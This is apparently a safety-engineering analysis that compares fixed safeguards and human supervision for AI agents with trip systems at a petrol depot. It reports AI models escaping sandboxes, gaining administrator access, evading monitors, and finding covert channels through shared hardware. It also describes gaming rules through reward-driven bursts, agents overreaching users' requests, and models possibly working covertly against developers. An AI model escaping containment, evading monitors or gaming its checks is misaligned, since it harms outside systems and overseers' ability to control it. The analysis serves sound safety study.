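Stopping is usually safe for a robot on a flat floor, though not if it blocks a fire exit. Confining the robot does little good if it can cause an accident inside its area, for example by opening a valve with its arm. Adelard therefore accepts the argument for a confined robot only if the robot can't create a hazard within its area, which may be true in an empty room but probably isn't in a pump room.

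CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI that replaces people doing hazardous work in a glovebox. They suggest that the risk of damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the benefit of reducing workers' radiation dose. An engineer could strengthen that argument by fitting a robot arm too weak to break the box.

### An agent on computers and networks

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that receives a goal and chooses its own steps, such as running programs or using websites. A fixed layer can record that the agent copied a file and where the copy went. But a backup and a theft may differ only in whether the owner agreed, which the layer usually can't detect.

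Isolation avoids this difficulty. If a computer should have no internet connection, a layer can block every connection without judging what each one is for. The protection then depends on whether the isolation is complete.

Stopping the agent prevents further actions but doesn't bring back data that has already left. According to Adelard, people monitoring a fully autonomous system would have to wait for it to enter an unsafe state, because they couldn't tell in advance whether a planned sequence of actions was correct. The tank has spare room above its trip level to allow for a delay. Holding outgoing files for an hour could provide a similar margin on a network, but it would also delay every legitimate transfer by an hour.

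| Condition | AI filling a tank | Mobile robot | Agent on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable sign of harm | Petrol level | Position, speed and distance, but not every effect on nearby objects | A forbidden connection, but rarely the misuse of a permitted one |
| Safe state in time | Closed valve | Usually a stop | Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done |
| Every route covered | Yes, if every inlet has protection | Only if the area contains nothing dangerous | Hard to show, because programs and machines share so many services |
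| Layer out of the AI's reach | Yes, with separate sensors and valves | Yes, with separate sensors and brakes | Depends on flaws in the layer and the agent's skill at finding them |

Adelard expects full autonomy to be limited to uses where every possible behaviour is safe, unless there is significant progress in assuring AI itself. Nobody can currently show that every possible behaviour is safe for a network agent with broad access.

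### An unknown demand rate

Even where the conditions hold, it may be unknown how often the AI's behaviour will require the layer to act. For random failures, this uncertainty matters less than it seems.

Analysts often estimate accidents by multiplying the demand rate by a layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), but this can greatly overestimate them when demands are frequent. The PFD is half the dangerous failure rate multiplied by the test interval, so a layer with a PFD of 0.001 and a yearly test fails dangerously 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. With one demand a day, this method gives 0.365 accidents a year, or one every 2.7 years, which is impossible for a layer that fails so rarely.

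The simple multiplication works only when demands are rare. A more general formula, with demands arriving at random and staff repairing the layer after each accident or failed test, is:

Accident rate = F × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / DT]

F is the layer's dangerous failure rate, D is the number of demands a year, and T is the test interval in years. The part in square brackets is the chance that a demand arrives after the layer fails but before the next test finds the failure.

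| Demands a year | Years between accidents, by simple multiplication | Years between accidents, by the fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,300 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,360 |
| 10 | 100 | 560 |
| 365 | 2.7 | 501 |

However often the AI errs, accidents from random failures never become more frequent than one in 500 years.

If that isn't good enough, more frequent testing helps little. With one demand a day, monthly tests would lengthen the interval only from 501 to 517 years, because a demand nearly always reveals the failure before a test does. The operator needs a layer that fails less often, or a second one that fails independently.

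Constant use can also raise the failure rate. If a valve jams once in 100,000 closings, closing it every day adds 0.00365 failures a year. Added to the original 0.002, that shortens the interval to about 177 years.

Using many copies raises the total further. A company that ran 10,000 agents, each behind its own layer of this quality, would have about 20 random failures a year. The CNSC, the UK ONR and the US NRC also warn of common-cause failure when several reactors use the same AI system.

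### Gaps in the rules

The limit of one accident in 500 years doesn't cover actions that the rules fail to block. If the designers forgot a second inlet, the AI can overfill the tank through it from the first day, even if every part of the layer works. The yearly test won't reveal the problem because technicians test the valve the designers knew about.

Suppose one action in a million falls into such a gap. Running 4,600 random tests, enough to support a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, would have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. A controller that makes one decision a day would reach the gap about once in 2,700 years, while an agent that tries 10,000 actions a day would reach it about once in 100 days.

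That calculation still assumes the agent acts at random. Someone who tries a six-digit lock's combinations in random order, without repeats, needs about 500,000 attempts on average. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, they need at most 60. An AI that gets similar feedback, such as a higher reward for coming closer to its goal, can also find a gap far faster than random testing would suggest.

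An AI can defeat the layer without intending to. Suppose a rule caps the average flow of petrol into a tank over each minute to prevent pressure surges. An AI rewarded for finishing early might learn to send the petrol in short bursts, which satisfy the rule but still cause surges. The AI's learning has changed the demands on the layer, so earlier test results no longer apply.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the company's own tests. A model trained for long tasks failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI observed that persistence gives such a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

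### Two escapes at OpenAI

Two incidents at OpenAI show that a boundary can fail because of its design or its configuration. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, during cybersecurity evaluations in July. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

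| | July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed boundary | A sandbox with no internet access | A training environment with a stored copy of the web and no live internet |
| Fault | Design: a shared service connected the sandbox to the internet and had unknown flaws | Configuration: an error in the network settings |
| External system reached | Hugging Face, among others | A public chatbot |
| Main changes afterwards | Stronger isolation, and controls meant to hold even if one service fails | A pause, a search for weaknesses, and stronger containment |

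OpenAI had deliberately connected the shared service so that models could install software, and it had tested and validated the sandbox. An inspector who checked only the settings might have found nothing wrong.

After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service, but agents had regained internet access by 8 July. By 19 July they had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, so they could alter some of the infrastructure they ran on.

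Agents pushed hardest against the boundary when they had no obvious way to succeed within it. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of public ChatGPT. This would reduce the number of demands, but the flaws would remain. In the earlier example, an agent that found a gap once in 100 days would instead find one in 10,000 days. A hundred such agents working at once would again find one every 100 days.

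The September boundary was stricter. OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, but a model got out through the configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system, which includes AI models that review other models' behaviour, flagged the breach within 15 minutes. Learned protection therefore caught a breach that the fixed boundary had let through, but only after the model had reached an outside system, so the monitors limited the escape but didn't prevent it.

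After July, OpenAI kept a few connected services for measurement, logging and authentication. It then used its own agents to look for more weaknesses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in almost all of these services that allowed limited internet access. OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network restrictions.

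In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no internet route they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is weaker than saying there was no route, because it depends on how hard the agents tried and whether the monitors work, so it can't serve as evidence for the fixed boundary alone. The agents also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to separate them from the underlying computers, and a way to communicate through shared hardware, which a firewall can't block because the messages never cross the network.

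Other incidents followed the same general pattern. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists a separate account of unauthorised model activity that affected Australian government websites. Business Standard reports that Anthropic disclosed that its own models had carried out self-directed attacks or unsanctioned actions on outside systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* includes Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI. The problem was evidently not limited to OpenAI, though OpenAI's incidents alone show that both design and configuration can fail.

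### A shorter list of allowed actions

Supporters of fixed protection can reply that the sandboxes allowed too much. Designers can permit a few actions and block the rest, instead of trying to forbid every dangerous one. If an AI can choose among ten commands, it has 100,000 possible sequences of five, and a team could test them all. With 1,000 commands, it has a million billion.

The tank's AI might be allowed to send only one number, the requested flow. This would leave few options even for an AI that searches for a gap in the fixed layer.

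But a short list helps only if each permitted item is simple. Even a list of three items can leave a large gap if one of them is a big program that communicates with other programs. At OpenAI, installing software was one permitted use of the network, and the service that handled it was complicated enough to contain several unknown flaws.

OpenAI has since narrowed its list in a different way. Engadget reports that agents in training can still use browsers and other computer tools, but only with saved web pages in a closed environment. OpenAI says live access isn't needed for training or for most evaluation. However, a model trained on saved pages may handle live ones badly.

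Keeping a large training system closed also takes work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer as saying that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. Suppose 1,000 researchers each make one change a week, and one change in 10,000 opens a gap. About five new gaps would appear every year, although each researcher would open one less than once a century on average.

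Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that fully separating AI data centres from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's closed environment seems to avoid part of that burden, but in August OpenAI said many workloads were still paused until it could move them to stricter security. Anthropic began restricting its newer models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy, so neither company bears the burden alone.

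Another way to keep the AI useful is to let it work freely in isolation and check only the result. Adelard gives the example of an AI that searches for a good design while conventional software evaluates each proposal. Most of the proposals can fail, because the operator needs only one good design.

This requires a very reliable checker. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 designs for a pipe layout, only one of which is good, and the checker passes the good one but also 1% of the bad ones. It will approve about 11 designs, ten of them bad. If the AI also learns which designs pass, it may produce more bad designs that the checker wrongly approves. The method suits problems where engineers can state exactly what makes an answer safe.

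Most customers, however, want agents that act on live systems. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and increasingly on the model's own behaviour and controls in the surrounding system as the model gains wider access. It also concluded from the July incident that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. The strictest fixed limits are therefore available mainly before the agent starts the work people want it for.

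### Safety cases for AI training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case for frontier AI as an argument about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. But in both of OpenAI's escapes, the harm came before deployment. On 29 September, OpenAI proposed initial guidelines for safety cases that cover training.

As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains, the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. They don't cover the model's later use inside or outside the company. A case would combine three kinds of evidence:

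- alignment training, including steps to avoid rewarding models for cheating
- containment, including repeated attempts to break out of the sandbox and tests of every service a model could touch
- monitoring, with alerts that can pause a training run automatically

Of these, containment comes closest to a fixed protective layer. OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, which would help investigators after an escape. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

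One difficulty is that the model changes during the period the case covers. The case could state the highest level of model capability the sandbox has been shown to contain, and lapse once the model in training exceeds it. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the difficulty by having versions of the model saved during training attack the sandbox, subject to a safety analysis, so the attackers improve along with the model.

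Failed attacks are hard to turn into a probability, unlike a trip's results in random tests. If an agent spends a week attacking a sandbox and finds no way out, the result depends on the agent's skill and whether it tried its best. No formula comparable to the one for random tests gives the chance that a better agent will escape next month.

By late October, OpenAI had made intensive attacks of this kind part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can proceed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought fully implementing the proposal would greatly improve on current practice but was unsure it would be enough.

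Outside assessors may provide some of the missing evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November for work meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This is directly relevant to the sandbox tests because a model that worked against its developers might not report a weakness it had found. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will get less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised.

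OpenAI's leaders later proposed common standards under which companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base these levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. An inspector can independently measure the level in a depot's tank, but nobody yet has an equally open way to tell when an AI has become more capable than the safety case for its training allows.

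## Human supervision and operating rules as safeguards around AI

When no fixed safeguard can limit what an AI does, its users have to rely on people. A supervisor can watch the AI and stop it, and its developer can follow rules on when to release a model or pause its training. In ONR's four-step ranking, a supervisor pressing a stop button comes third, because a person has to activate the equipment, and a developer's rules come fourth.

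People are already the main check on many AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Before a depot could count a supervisor as a safeguard in its safety case, it would have to ask whether the person can see the fault and has time to act on it, how often they will be needed, and whether they will stay in practice. Assessors ask the same questions about any human action.

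### What the supervisor is there to do

Adelard describes three levels of supervision, which would look like this at the tank:

- **Human-in-command:** an operator asks the AI for a filling plan, and the AI does nothing else.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI proposes each important step, and the operator approves or refuses it.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the AI fills the tank by itself while the operator watches and can step in.

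Adelard considers human-in-the-loop the most realistic level for nuclear sites, with human-in-command for more critical work or for introducing a new system. It warns that approving decisions one by one may not suit an AI that acts quickly or handles a lot of data. The supervision an AI needs depends on how serious its failure would be, how independently it acts and what a person can learn from its interface. If it acts so independently that people could only read its logs afterwards, the operator may have to reduce its autonomy. ONR's 30-minute rule is based on the similar idea that designers should leave people enough time to act.

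Supervisors have to suspect that something may be wrong, confirm that there is an error, find its cause and prevent further harm. Adelard says the initial suspicion depends greatly on experience. Some faults give no grounds for suspicion, because a wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one.

### Faults that look like success

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to do programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but was wrong. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling highly confident. They still checked the code, but some ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread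 it.

An older experiment shows how much bad advice can affect radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An AI wrong this often would be a poor product, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

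Asking an AI to explain its advice may not stop people from following it when it is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without it. The review adds that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in a wrong recommendation.

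A supervisor who is unsure should stop the AI and investigate, but AI advice may discourage people from admitting doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. In one experiment, 310 people in the United States were given six questions, with or without the option of consulting an AI, and could decline to answer each one.

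*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, provides some evidence against the fear that doctors simply copy what the AI writes. It compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and a statistical test could barely distinguish the two sets. But the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

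### One dangerous request among many

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each takes ten seconds to check, a supervisor would need almost 28 hours to check them all. Developers therefore let routine actions through and require approval for the rest, but that still leaves many requests to review.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a failure in itself.

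To find out whether people would catch a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that judges each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

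By the measure used for a trip, the testers had a probability of failure on demand of 0.86. A depot can normally claim a probability no lower than 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm.

Using both checks would have helped very little. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The two checks' failures were not independent, since the testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed.

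Anthropic was testing its own product, which it wanted to make the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Even so, a result of 13.6% would have to improve a lot before anyone could claim one failure in ten.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people did considerably better in a different setting. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on automated review by a model, and the third group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action.

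The standing rules gave the weakest protection. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved many of the requests that followed. They let through 148 overreaching actions, about 60% of the total. Based on the differences Yan reports, the figure was about 40% when people were asked to approve each action and 46% with automated review. Those two figures are too close to tell apart in a study of this size.

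The studies' results may differ because problems were more frequent in one than in the other. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreaches, whereas Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. If that explanation is right, supervisors do worst when the AI rarely does something wrong.

Users also switch off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips approvals or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py"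 looks routine but doesn't show what the program does.

### Keeping supervisors in practice

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer use also applies to people who supervise AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. If someone misses too many, their employer can give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. Supervisors can also take turns doing the task without the AI.

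Planting errors for a supervisor to catch would test the supervisor roughly as a yearly test checks a trip, and it would make errors less rare. The results could also set a limit on the supervisor's miss rate. Catching 29 planted errors in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the supervisor misses no more than one in ten. This could be done within weeks, but the planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and people would learn to recognise them.

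Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the record of an agent's actions. A new design helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. More confidence without more accuracy could make supervision worse.

Experience may change how people supervise AI agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned which actions to check, but the study doesn't show how many harmful actions they missed.

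### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Supervisors must be able to intervene and halt the system.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that supervisors be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some uses of biometric identification, it also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

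These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

It will be hard to tell whether a company complies with a requirement for human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily measure whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that a stop button exists and is connected, and that kind of check would have helped at Buncefield. But to check that a supervisor will press the button in time, the inspector would need something like planted errors to see how the supervisor responds. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy if people don't notice the bias happening. In interviews before their experiment,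 Dissanayake and colleagues found that some people recognised their lapses only afterwards.

### A developer's promise to pause

A developer's operating rules apply earlier than supervision does. If a rule keeps a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, nobody has to catch that model's mistakes. The main questions about such a rule are what triggers it, who can change it and who checks that the company follows it.

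Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, linked levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy now requires a delay in two situations:

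- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, unless it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their overall protection, and delay until it does.

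Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to cut corners. An assessor would call this a dependence between the demand and the safeguard, because competition both creates the need for the rule and removes the duty to follow it.

Anthropic's argument still needs an answer, because a lone developer's pause might protect nobody if a rival soon builds the same model, whereas a depot's trip protects the people nearby whether or not other depots have one. Anthropic concludes that outside bodies should judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. Until that happens, the public has a weaker promise than before. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

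### The pauses that followed

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work after their models broke into outside systems. Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in August, and OpenAI gave more detail in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the Associated Press covered OpenAI's second.

| Announced | Company | What it paused | How long |
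|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments; it also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

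Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best example here of a release rule used as a preventive safeguard, because OpenAI made the decision before the public could use the model.

These pauses show that AI companies can choose to stop valuable work even with competitors close behind. Anthropic did so after dropping its pledge, and neither of its two conditions for a delay involves an incident, so its own rules don't seem to have required the pause. But the training pauses came after other organisations had been harmed, and each company decided when to resume. Outsiders can't count how often a company should have paused but didn't, so they can't work out a success rate from these pauses.

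Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That is worth stating, but to earn credit in a depot's safety case, a filling procedure must specify the fill level at which staff have to stop the pump, not just leave them free to stop it.

### Who can change the rule, and who checks

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes. It issued four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. The later changes were mostly small, and one of them strengthened outside review.

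The same two officers normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. If the decision rests heavily on the argument that competitors would create the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports.

About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic selects these reviewers, and since version 3.2 the trust has had to approve its choice. A British nuclear operator, by comparison, doesn't choose its regulator.

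Anthropic's record of its own lapses shows how a company can depart from such rules and then loosen them. In its first year under the policy, it finished one set of evaluations three days late and ran some without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and later lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but a depot that doubled the time between tests of its trip would have to justify doing so to someone else.

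The trigger is also hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Staff at a petrol depot would have a similar problem if they had to estimate the fuel level by eye, under pressure to finish the delivery.

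### Harms that nobody wrote a limit for

People can notice harms that no written limit covers. A worker might smell petrol going into a diesel tank, for example.

People also know what they meant by an instruction. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches from a remote server, but the user may have wanted to remove only the copies on their own computer, and no fixed rule could determine which they meant.

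Anthropic's classifier has the same problem. In a test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch such actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

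People can notice a hazard only if they have enough time and can follow what the system is doing. A worker can smell petrol, but a person reading an agent's commands may not be able to tell what they will do. In the July escape at OpenAI, nobody stopped the agents for at least eleven days, though people might have recognised the harm at once if they had seen it.

### Where each deserves credit

The evidence suggests giving credit by task, not by whether the safeguard is a person.

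| Task | Credit a safety case could reasonably claim |
|---|---|
| Approving a long stream of routine requests | None, unless planted errors show otherwise |
| Approving a plan or a rare, irreversible step, with its effects in plain words | Up to the rate that planted errors support |
| Answering an alarm from a sensor that the AI can't affect, with time to act | At best one failure in ten, as for any alarm |
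| Stopping an AI that acts faster than a person can read | None |
| Reading logs afterwards | None for preventing the first accident, though it may prevent the next |
| A company's rule against release until a model passes a stated test | Some, if outsiders can check the test and the company can't waive it alone |
| A company's freedom to pause | None in advance |

User behavior gives some support for counting plan approval as a safeguard. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully.

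A fixed layer deserves more credit than a supervisor for any limit that a sensor can measure. The gap is probably wider for an AI than at an ordinary plant because an AI can make many requests quickly. If nobody can specify the limit, a fixed layer deserves no credit, and even a supervisor who misses half the errors is worth having. At the depot, the trip should enforce the level limit, and a person should confirm before each delivery which fuel is going into which tank. That decision comes up about three times a week, and pumping can be delayed until the person confirms.
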